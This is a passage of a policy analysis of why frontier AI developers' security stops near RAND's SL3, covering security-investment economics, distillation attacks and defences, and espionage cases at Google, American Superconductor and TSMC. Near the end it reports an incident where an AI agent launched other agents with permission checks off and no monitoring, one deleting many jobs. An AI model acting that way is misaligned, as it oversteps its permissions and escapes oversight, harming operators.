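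Companies can also spend too much on security. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, points out that people who buy locks or safes without coordinating may buy more than is good for society, partly because a better lock can send the burglar next door. Similarly, if one AI company's security sends extortionists to another AI company, society may gain nothing. Such overspending is much less likely when the threat is a state that wants one particular model than when it is ordinary crime.

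A company may also recover part of the benefit its spending gives others by charging them for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this for model safety, using a cost formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. In the paper, one AI developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the model behaves badly. Even if its own reputation never suffers, the developer has a reason to make the model safer, because it can negotiate a higher fee for a model that is worth more to its customers. But the customers keep part of the benefit, so the developer may still invest too little.

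The same could happen with security that customers will pay extra for, but many of the people harmed by a stolen model have no contract with the developer through which to pay for it. Tsoy covers everyday accidents such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks, where this difference would matter most.

Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophes and the protection of national assets. They assumed that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that a certain loss of $1 million is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million. Few governments would treat a small chance of a national disaster that way, so the figures for society in these examples are probably too low.

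Risk-neutrality is a better assumption for a large company than for a small one, at least when the loss is small compared with the company's reserves. A developer with reserves like Anthropic's could survive a $10 billion theft. A smaller one might not, so it would have reason to buy more security than the formulas imply, though still to ensure its own survival rather than to prevent losses to others.

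### Attackers who respond

In the basic model, the attacker doesn't react to anything. The chance of an attack is fixed, and the company can only make an attack less likely to succeed. Ebel and Mitra replaced this with a contest in two moves. The company first chooses its security. The attacker then looks at the chance *s* that a single attempt will succeed and decides how many attempts, *y*, to make. Each attempt costs *c*, and success is worth *G*. The attacker chooses *y* to make this as large as possible:

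*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*

If *s* is below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), the attacker can't expect to recover the cost of trying and makes no attempt. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that reduces *s* to this threshold the "price of deterrence".

One example uses the first Gordon–Loeb formula. The company's loss and the attacker's prize are both 10 units, and an attempt costs 1 unit and has a 75 percent chance of success before the company spends anything on security. As the company begins to spend, the attacker first makes more attempts, up to a peak of about 3.7 when the company has spent about 2.2 units. The number of attempts then falls as spending rises, and the attacker stops once the company has spent about 6.9 units.

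For the same figures, the original model puts the best amount to spend at only about 1.7 units. At that level of spending, the attacker would try three or four times, and the chance of a theft would be about 69 percent, not the 27 percent the company would expect. The company does better to pay the 6.9 units, even though this is 92 percent of the loss that the original model would lead it to expect.

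So a commercially minded company may have a reason to spend far more than Gordon and Loeb suggested. This is the strongest support for the commercial argument in the economic literature, but it holds only if the company can afford to deter the attacker. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), a longer version of the work, shows that the company's best choice is always one of three: pay the full price of deterrence, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing. A small change in the company's starting position can switch the best choice from one to another.

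The next table applies their model to the AI developer from the first example, with a starting risk of 50 percent for each attempt and a private loss of $10 billion. The first row might describe an extortionist, and the other two a state whose operations each cost $10 million, the top of RAND's range for OC4.

| Value of the secret to the attacker | Cost of each attempt | Price of deterrence | Company's best choice |
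|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | $0.9 billion | Pay it |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $4.9 billion | Pay it |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $50 billion | Spend nothing |

In the last row, deterrence would cost the company five times as much as the theft. Spending less doesn't help much, because the attacker makes up for better defences with more attempts. If the company does nothing, the attacker makes nine or ten attempts and almost certainly succeeds, but every alternative is worse for the company's profits. If the private loss were $1 billion, the company would give up on deterrence in the middle row too. But if the total loss were $100 billion, spending the $50 billion on deterrence would be worthwhile for society, whoever paid.

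The table makes deterrence look more precise than it is. Ebel and Mitra assume that the company understands how the attacker makes decisions and that neither side learns from failed attempts. A company can hardly have that understanding of a foreign intelligence service. A state may also give little weight to cost in an operation that its leaders personally ordered.

In *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (2006), Kjell Hausken reached a similar result by treating attackers as competitors for a firm's assets. In his model, a firm invests in security when the return it requires from the investment is greater than the average level of attack, or when formal control requirements oblige it to. When attacks are heavy enough, the firm invests only because of those requirements.

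### What doesn't depend on the formula

Nobody has measured how fast the risk of theft falls with spending at a frontier developer, and evidence from elsewhere is thin. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, described their model as "at least partially confirmed" by tests in several settings. Ebel and Mitra cite one study of Japanese local governments, a different setting from an AI company facing foreign spies, which found significant correlations between the governments' security investments and their vulnerabilities. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of the model's original formulas matches any real case.

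Still, a company that maximises expected profit will never spend more on security than the private loss it expects without that security. This limit holds whether spending can rise smoothly or only in large steps, and whether the attacker tries once or many times, although repeated attempts can push the expected loss close to the whole of *L*. Such a company will therefore refuse a $3 billion measure if it expects to lose less than $3 billion without it.

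Under any formula, too, a larger loss never justifies less security. If a measure is worth its price when a theft costs $10 billion, it is also worth it when a theft costs $100 billion. So society will want at least as much protection as the company does, except where security just moves the attack to another victim. The difference is uncertain and sometimes zero. In the stepped example, the company and society agree about SL3 and disagree only about the next step.

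Mitch and colleagues reached a compatible view without a formal model. They rated self-regulation low for the security it would achieve and gave the highest rating to government-enforced standards, which they thought had the best chance of stopping state attackers. The ratings were judgements based on case studies and interviews, so they can't show how large the gap is either.

The prediction that companies will stop trying to defend against the strongest attackers is less certain, because it depends on how much spending reduces the risk from them. Weights that leave a data centre only through a few controlled channels may be closer to the first formula, in which spending keeps reducing the risk at a useful rate even if the attacker starts with a large advantage. Research methods that hundreds of employees know are probably closer to the second, so the prediction is more likely to hold for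 them.

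## What the leading companies have built, and where it stops

A frontier developer that bought security only to protect its profits would defend itself well against criminals and competitors, but would buy only the cheaper defences against spies. None of the leading companies publishes a full account of its security, but press reports, Anthropic's safety documents and its filing to investors give a fairly good picture of what they have bought.

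### Offices, staff and servers

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Times reported on how large technology companies defend themselves against state espionage. According to Constantin, who summarised the article, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA). Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other Meta staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

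Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA. Its filing to investors suggests a business reason for these measures. A company that sells shares has to tell buyers what could hurt their investment, and Anthropic's filing warned of infiltration by job applicants with false identities.

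These measures are cheap for companies of this size. Forty former intelligence officers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. OpenAI hired Mahairas in August 2025, more than a year before it found the recorder in its conference room, so its security effort was not simply a reaction to that discovery.

Turnstiles and closed buildings mostly protect algorithmic secrets, since they stop people from overhearing conversations and reading whiteboards, while the weights sit in data centres elsewhere. This fits the commercial motive, which is stronger for protecting methods from foreign states than for protecting weights from them. But it is weak evidence of that motive, because companies could also have chosen these measures for being much easier to put in place than an isolated data centre.

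Anthropic has published the most about protecting weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's 186-page risk report, lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, and two people must approve any access to the weights. Computers run only approved programs. Staff log in with physical security keys, and those with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations, and a central team's software looks for unusual activity. Most of these are the kinds of measures RAND recommends at SL2 and SL3. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies them.

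Some of its plans went further. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards models need as they become more capable. An October 2024 entry describes plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweep offices for listening devices and buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers. Office sweeps are a defence against spies more than ordinary thieves, so Anthropic was already thinking about spies in 2024. The defences it chose cost little and don't slow research much.

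The commercial motive doesn't fully explain these controls. Anthropic's policy requires stronger security, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that cross certain thresholds of dangerous capability. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. When Anthropic put it into effect in May 2025, the company described the security half as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors" and tied the other half to preventing dangerous misuse. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights can stop a terrorist's accomplice as well as a competitor's spy, so the control alone doesn't show why the company adopted it. A company that cared only about profit would probably have adopted most of these controls too, though perhaps later.

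### Distillation, where the motive is plainest

The commercial motive is easier to see in the fight over distillation, because the people doing the copying are competitors. A company that wants to copy a stronger model sends it a large number of questions or tasks and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to give the same answers, adjusting the weights to make this total as small as possible:

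−Σ log *p*(next token | the question and the answer so far)

Here *p* is the probability that the copying model gives to the token the stronger model produced. A token adds about 2.3 to the total if *p* is 0.1, but only about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9. As the total falls, the copying model's answers become more like the stronger model's. The copier doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and its own model can have a different size and architecture. Developers use the same technique legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

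Distillation can be very cheap. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model measurably better at certain high-risk tasks. If each transcript is 20,000 tokens long and the attacker pays $10 per million tokens, 10,000 transcripts cost $2,000 and a million cost $200,000. The attacker also has to pay for computers and for ways around the developer's restrictions, and the resulting model will usually fall well short of the original. Still, a company that trains large models could easily afford to spend this much.

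In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six AI companies based in China of distillation on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the targets included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes distillation as an attempt to understand how a model reasons as well as to capture its answers.

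Anthropic made a similar accusation that month in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It said seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, had carried out distillation attacks on its models since February, as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them, but it can also check its own customer records, where a distillation campaign leaves thousands of requests. Developers therefore have far more direct evidence of what they lose to distillation than of what they lose to spies.

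Developers can bar customers in certain countries, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and hide the parts of an answer that would most help someone copy the model. A model that reasons in steps produces a long record of its reasoning, and another model can learn much more from that record than from the final answer. Since Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Anthropic has shown customers a summary of this record by default. It later began protecting the short explanations a model writes between uses of tools such as search or code execution. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces any explanation of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

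To test the defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own products and measured how much they improved. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the gains on coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. By mid-July, the newer defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing for a few days after its launch. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get around them.

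OpenAI has also had trouble keeping its models' reasoning hidden. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long sessions. Xint, which described the flaw, says researchers could use it to move records of reasoning from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper.

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts honest customers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people might want a fuller view of what a model is doing but have to settle for a reduced one because of distillation. A developer that makes its product less useful to protect it from competitors is behaving much as a profit-seeking company would. Anthropic also gives a safety reason, that a copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The commercial and safety reasons rarely conflict here, because the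 copies that worry Anthropic on safety grounds also take its sales.

Better protection for the weights wouldn't prevent distillation, because the copier is a customer and the company sells the answers being copied. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens take up about 0.8 gigabytes, or 0.02 percent of the size of a 4-terabyte model. The yearly limit that RAND suggested at SL4 for each protected set of machines is about 250 times larger than that. A developer could prevent distillation completely by selling nothing, but that would cost it much more than the copying does. So it makes distillation slower and more expensive, and tolerates what remains.

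A model that isn't on general sale should be safer from distillation, but only if the developer controls who can reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies labelling data for it had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed off access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Mowshowitz thought distillation would have been by far the most worrying use of the key.

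Defences against distillation may also make the weights a more attractive target. In its August report, Anthropic reasoned that as it checks customers more strictly and hides more of its models' reasoning, other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model become harder, which makes stealing the weights more appealing. A developer that protects its sales this way therefore needs stronger security for its weights. But the added risk comes mostly from attackers who can steal weights, including the states that its current protections are not designed to stop.

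### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at SL3 and that this is well below what they would need against a country like China. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta adds that such measures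 could slow AI model development.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said more bluntly that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also saw a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. If their warnings are sincere, they know the harm a theft would do to others and still don't pay to prevent it. A company that maximises profit would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to pay and couldn't risk falling behind its competitors.

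Anthropic disputed the rating, saying that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise score, since an outside assessor can miss controls that a company keeps secret. But an outsider can also miss failures, so better access might have lowered the rating. The dispute is about whether Anthropic has reached SL3, and nobody is suggesting that it has reached SL4.

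Anthropic's August report says that ASL-3 security is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that use new combinations of zero-days. The standard therefore largely covers attackers who can hurt a company's sales, and leaves out some whose thefts may do more harm to everyone else.

Sophisticated insiders fit this pattern less well. A skilled employee who sells the weights to a competitor could cost Anthropic a lot of money, and RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals. So Anthropic's standard is narrower than SL3 in this respect, which may be part of what Rosen meant. The standard might still cover an employee like Ding, who simply uploaded files to a personal account, depending on what counts as sophisticated.

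Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, shortly before putting it into effect the same month. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's log, a footnote revised on 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the change removed from the standard many of the people an intelligence service would try to recruit.

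Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard, and that it is investing heavily to meet it. If Anthropic is right, Google, Meta and xAI also fall short. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, and the claim makes its own shortfall look more normal. RAND's reviews, as the newspaper described them, covered only Anthropic and OpenAI.

The gap matters for more than model weights. On 2 December the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data around the world. Such a discovery could fit in a short document, so limits on large file transfers would not protect it. If a foreign intelligence service copied it, the company would lose few customers, but the service might then read messages it had been collecting for years. This is a more concrete example than any in the economic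 models of a theft with a small private loss and a very large external one.

### Why they might stop there

Companies that care only about profit would stop near SL3 if the next level cost more than it saved them. They might also stop there because SL4 doesn't work, or because they are too rushed, don't know how serious the threat is, or are careless. These explanations lead to different predictions.

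| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies buy cheap defences against states and turn down expensive ones that would work | A developer pays for SL4 although no customer, insurer or law demands it |
| Technical infeasibility | Companies own every useful SL4 measure on the market and lack only what nobody can supply | They have left available measures unbought |
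| Haste | Security falls behind while a company grows quickly, then catches up | The gap remains after growth slows |
| Missing threat intelligence | Companies spend more once someone shows them what states are doing | A well-informed company changes nothing |
| Neglect | Companies make basic mistakes that would be cheap to fix, including ones that help criminals | Failures are rare except where protection is expensive |

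The case that companies can't feasibly keep out state-backed hackers became a little stronger in December. Officials suspect that hackers tied to China used AI tools to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Those agencies don't need to make a profit, and they have strong reasons to keep China out. If they can't, a company may be right to think it would waste its money trying.

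But SL4 is only meant to stop most operations by leading states, so a successful attack on an agency doesn't make it worthless. Infeasibility is a good explanation for why developers haven't reached SL5, but a much weaker one for SL4. A developer can hire ten people who have experience with state hackers, give its security team the power to block a product, and move the weights of its internal models to separate machines. An auditor could check in a few weeks whether OpenAI and Anthropic have done these things. If they have done all three and still fall short of SL4, infeasibility becomes a much more convincing explanation.

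Rosen favours giving the companies classified threat assessments and expert help from the government, which suggests that she thinks missing information is part of the problem. The companies probably do lack details, such as which employee a foreign intelligence service has approached or which supplier it has broken into, but they probably understand the general danger. Anthropic names state attackers in its own report and takes advice from a former deputy director of the CIA, and a former head of the NSA sits on OpenAI's board. These advisers can't pass on secrets they learned in government, but they can certainly warn executives that China steals technology.

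The government could test this explanation cheaply by giving some developers detailed briefings and seeing what they do. A company that lacked only information should strengthen all its defences, while one guided by profit would be more likely to fix only the weakness it had heard about.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed is evidence of neglect. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off and no monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the computers, so a spy who deleted nothing might have been harder to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on those machines.

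The contractors with the access key had also found a gap that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic admitted that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Filters meant to block dangerous biology questions had been off on those platforms for nearly a year, and the setting that turned them off had also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. In another case that Mowshowitz describes, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when problems at OpenAI led it to review its records. OpenAI has had weaknesses too. Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that one of them let someone in a bug-hunting programme use Claude to break into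 ChatGPT.

A careful profit-seeking company would have fixed most of these problems, because the fixes were cheap and competitors and criminals, as well as spies, could have exploited some of the gaps. So neglect probably explains part of why the companies fall short of SL3, although no company would find it worthwhile to prevent every mistake. Most of these failures are public only because Anthropic chose to disclose them, so the evidence is lopsided. A competitor that discloses less may have made the same mistakes or worse ones. Mowshowitz found several of the failures alarming but was glad that Anthropic had disclosed them.

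Anthropic deliberately excluded state attackers from its standard. The company made that decision openly and kept to it for more than a year.

Anthropic says that protection is getting harder because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose own security is uneven, and because attackers are improving faster than defences. CyberScoop describes a case from Anthropic's threat report in which criminals went from a developer's stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An AI developer that stopped improving its security after reaching SL3 would soon fall below that level, so it may have to work hard just to keep its rating.

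Haste is hard to separate from profit, because much of the hurry is commercial. If a month's delay costs a company $1 billion in sales, skipping a slow security measure is both hasty and profitable. The two explanations differ when a company is hurrying for another reason, such as a belief that the world will be safer if it reaches powerful AI before less careful developers do. Such a company might accept financial losses to strengthen its security, as long as it kept its place in the race.

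Anthropic shows some sign of this. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry. As Mowshowitz summarises them, theft of model weights should not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic thus recommends that everyone protect against insiders whom its own standard leaves out. A company might take this position because it would accept the cost if its competitors had to bear it too, or because making a recommendation costs nothing.

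The growth of Anthropic's business tests the profit explanation, which predicts that a company will buy more security as it has more to lose. Anthropic's sales have multiplied since 2025, yet the protection it described in August 2026 left out the same attackers as the standard it adopted in May 2025. It may have spent far more on stopping criminals in the meantime. But for the profit explanation to hold, either theft by a state must still cost Anthropic little, or the step up to SL4 must be too expensive for even this growth to justify. Both are plausible, but no published figures support either.

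An unreleased model is a sharper test of a company's security. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, which the company intends to use only internally. On an evaluation of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to outside users. A rival state would have good reason to steal a model that speeds up AI research. Protecting it should also cost less than protecting a released model, because it has no outside customers and limiting the data that leaves its machines would lose no sales.

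If lost sales were the main obstacle to SL4, Anthropic should protect Model 2 much better than the models it sells. Mowshowitz writes that the company is still taking only ASL-3 precautions, even though it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole this model. Anthropic may have extra protections that it keeps secret. If it doesn't, probably either the obstacle is the much tighter restrictions its researchers would have to work under, or the company hasn't added the protections yet.

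The present evidence suggests that different causes explain different parts of the gap. Companies can't build SL5 alone. They probably hold back from SL4 mainly because it would slow their research, and whether to attribute that to profit or haste depends on why they want to move fast. Basic mistakes explain some of the gap between their current security and a solid SL3. Missing intelligence seems to be the least important cause, though it may be the easiest to fix.

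Internal records would do more than another outside rating to settle why companies' security stops where it does. A security team that wants an isolated network or a shorter list of people with access has to ask for it, and someone has to approve or refuse the request. If the reason given for refusing is that the change would delay the next model, the explanation is haste or profit. If the reason given is that the equipment doesn't exist, the explanation is infeasibility. If nobody asked, neglect and ignorance become much more likely.

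## What firms in other industries did when states stole their secrets

AI companies keep their security records private, and few have had secrets worth billions for more than a few years. Makers of wind turbine controls and computer chips have been losing secrets to foreign thieves for much longer. If commercial value were enough to make firms build security that could stop a state, some of these firms should have done so, at least after their first serious loss.

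Cases from other industries are an imperfect test, because it is rarely clear that a government was behind the theft. The public also hears mostly about thefts in which the thief sold or used the secrets, since those are the easiest to notice.

### Google after Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate systems. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) said that the attack came from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google did not say what intellectual property it had lost. Security researchers called the campaign Operation Aurora.

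The intruders also wanted something with no commercial value. According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google had evidence that a primary goal was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed this part of the attack had failed, but it also discovered that outsiders seemed to have been routinely reading the email of dozens of other campaigners for human rights in China without breaking into Google.

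The choice of targets suggests that a government was responsible, because a competitor has no use for an activist's email. Google stopped short of saying so, and the evidence never went to trial. *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010) describes the Chinese government's role as unclear.

Google immediately told its business customers that it was adding security measures. Over the following years it rebuilt its internal network in a programme called BeyondCorp. Most companies then trusted any computer on the office network, so an intruder who took over one machine could move on to others. Google began checking both the person and the device whenever someone opened an internal application, wherever they were working. It paid for this itself, and no regulator had ordered it.

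This is the best evidence for the commercial argument from any of these firms, but Google had a stronger commercial reason to act than the stolen property alone. The people at risk were its own email and document storage customers, who might have quickly left if they thought a foreign government could read their files.

AI developers also hold customers' confidential documents and conversations, and Google's example suggests that they will protect those well. The example is weaker evidence that they will protect model weights, because the people harmed by a stolen model may not be customers.

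BeyondCorp was also unusually attractive for a security measure because it made work easier for many staff, who could work from home or a hotel without first connecting to a private network. The measures that separate SL4 from SL3 mostly make work harder, so a company that willingly paid for BeyondCorp might still refuse to put its researchers in shielded rooms.

Google's response was not purely commercial either. In 2010 it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and gave up most of its search business in mainland China. A company that cared only about profit might have fixed its network quietly and stayed. The rebuild was better at stopping intruders than at stopping trusted staff such as Ding, who copied files at Google for a year.

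### American Superconductor and Sinovel

American Superconductor, based in Massachusetts, made the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Beijing turbine maker Sinovel, supplied three-quarters of its revenue, according to GBH (2018), a Boston public broadcaster. In early 2011 Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of American Superconductor's products and services.

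American Superconductor knew that doing business in China put its technology at risk, so it encrypted its software, and it was fairly sure that nobody at Sinovel could break the encryption. Sinovel got around the encryption by recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, he secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin. The indictment alleged that Sinovel had offered him a contract worth $1.7 million. In April, Sinovel refused a shipment and would not pay for earlier ones.

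The company's filings give a sense of the damage.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to December | $226.9 million (2010) | $47.9 million (2011) |
| Share price at the end of September | $31.10 (2010) | $3.93 (2011) |
| Market value of shares held by outside investors | $1,392 million (2010) | $149 million (2011) |

The revenue figures are from American Superconductor's *Form 10-Q*, and the later share figures are from its *Form 10-K* for the year to March 2012. The earlier share figures are from the annual report it filed a year earlier. Prosecutors said the theft caused the company to lose almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, and over $1 billion in shareholder equity. The judge found that the theft had cost the company more than $550 million.

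The theft doesn't explain the whole decline. The same quarterly filing shows revenue of $31.6 million for October to December 2010, down from an average of about $98 million in the previous two quarters. Recorded sales had fallen by two-thirds before Karabasevic downloaded the code. American Superconductor would have suffered badly even if Sinovel had lawfully switched to another supplier. The 87 percent fall in the share price reflects the loss of a dominant customer as well as a secret.

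A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, almost seven years after the theft. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million, only about a tenth of the loss the court found.

The Chinese government owned part of Sinovel. Daniel McGahn, American Superconductor's chief executive, said that his company complained to the government about the theft and that nothing happened. This suggests that the government tolerated the theft, but the jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade secret theft and wire fraud, none of which requires proof of state involvement. Sinovel also didn't need an intelligence service to hire one resentful engineer, and the $1.7 million contract is a little above the budget RAND gives for an OC3 attack.

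American Superconductor had plenty of reason to guard against this kind of theft. If its managers had put the chance of it at 5 percent a year, the expected loss would have been $27.5 million a year. Stricter limits on who could copy the source code would surely have cost much less. The company had protected its code against customers reverse-engineering the product, but not well enough against a customer hiring its staff. It was a fairly small firm in 2011, and a frontier developer today should know better, but a company can leave a fairly ordinary gap open even when its survival is at stake.

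Afterwards the company shrank and looked for other customers. It closed a site in Wisconsin, moved its headquarters to a smaller building and, by 2018, did very little business in China. McGahn called the Chinese market a trap. In Gordon and Loeb's model, these changes mostly reduced *L*, the loss from a successful theft, rather than the chance that a theft would succeed, because losing one customer would now do less damage.

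An AI developer can do something similar by replacing its models quickly, so that stolen weights soon lose their commercial value. That protects the developer's profits much better than it protects other people, because a six-month-old model may still be very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks.

A large AI developer is also less vulnerable. Anthropic has thousands of large customers, so losing a dishonest one couldn't suddenly eliminate three-quarters of its sales. A theft of weights is therefore less likely to ruin Anthropic than the Sinovel theft was to ruin American Superconductor. This lower risk weakens Anthropic's commercial motive to protect the weights.

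### Theft from chip makers

Details of an advanced 2-nanometre manufacturing process leaked from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he asked old colleagues for confidential information that would help Tokyo Electron win more orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

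The colleagues opened internal files on their work laptops, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with a phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database and logged in with the passwords of colleagues who didn't know what was going on, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Physical security keys, which RAND recommends at SL2, would have made the borrowed passwords less useful. The photographs would have been harder to prevent, because Chen Li-ming no longer worked at TSMC and presumably took them outside its offices, where a ban on phones would not have helped.

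TSMC's own investigators noticed irregularities and reported the case in July 2025. Its monitoring succeeded, though almost two years after the requests began. TSMC later promised to strengthen its internal controls.

TSMC apparently lost little business. According to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*, TSMC said during the investigation that Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was not a competitor and that the secrets had not spread further. The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but allowed it to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury instead.

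The prison sentences were severe by comparison. Chen Li-ming received ten years and Chen Wei-chieh six, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). Taiwan treats some of TSMC's methods as "national core key technologies" and punishes their theft under its National Security Act. In effect, its government has decided that a leak can harm the country beyond TSMC's own losses.

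As far as the court could tell, no state was behind this theft. The judge found that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to improve his performance at work, according to Lai and Chan (2026), in *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. A state may have been involved in a newer case. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents, after an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to China's military, according to James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. Charlene Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, reports that four former employees were indicted. A court has yet to test these accusations.

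Courts have had trouble establishing a state's role even in a case that governments pursued for years. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chip maker UMC, the Chinese state-controlled company Fujian Jinhua, and three people with stealing secrets from Micron, an American chip maker, to benefit Jinhua (US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*). Jinhua was to make memory chips at a $6 billion complex.

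The prosecutions had different outcomes. In June 2020 a Taiwanese court convicted UMC engineers and found that the Chinese government had backed the operation, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Engineers convicted of stealing trade secrets*. UMC then pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $60 million fine (US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*). It admitted only to receiving and possessing one stolen secret, and prosecutors dropped the allegation that it had conspired to commit economic espionage, as UMC (2020) stressed in its announcement. In February 2024 a US judge acquitted Jinhua of all charges because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported.

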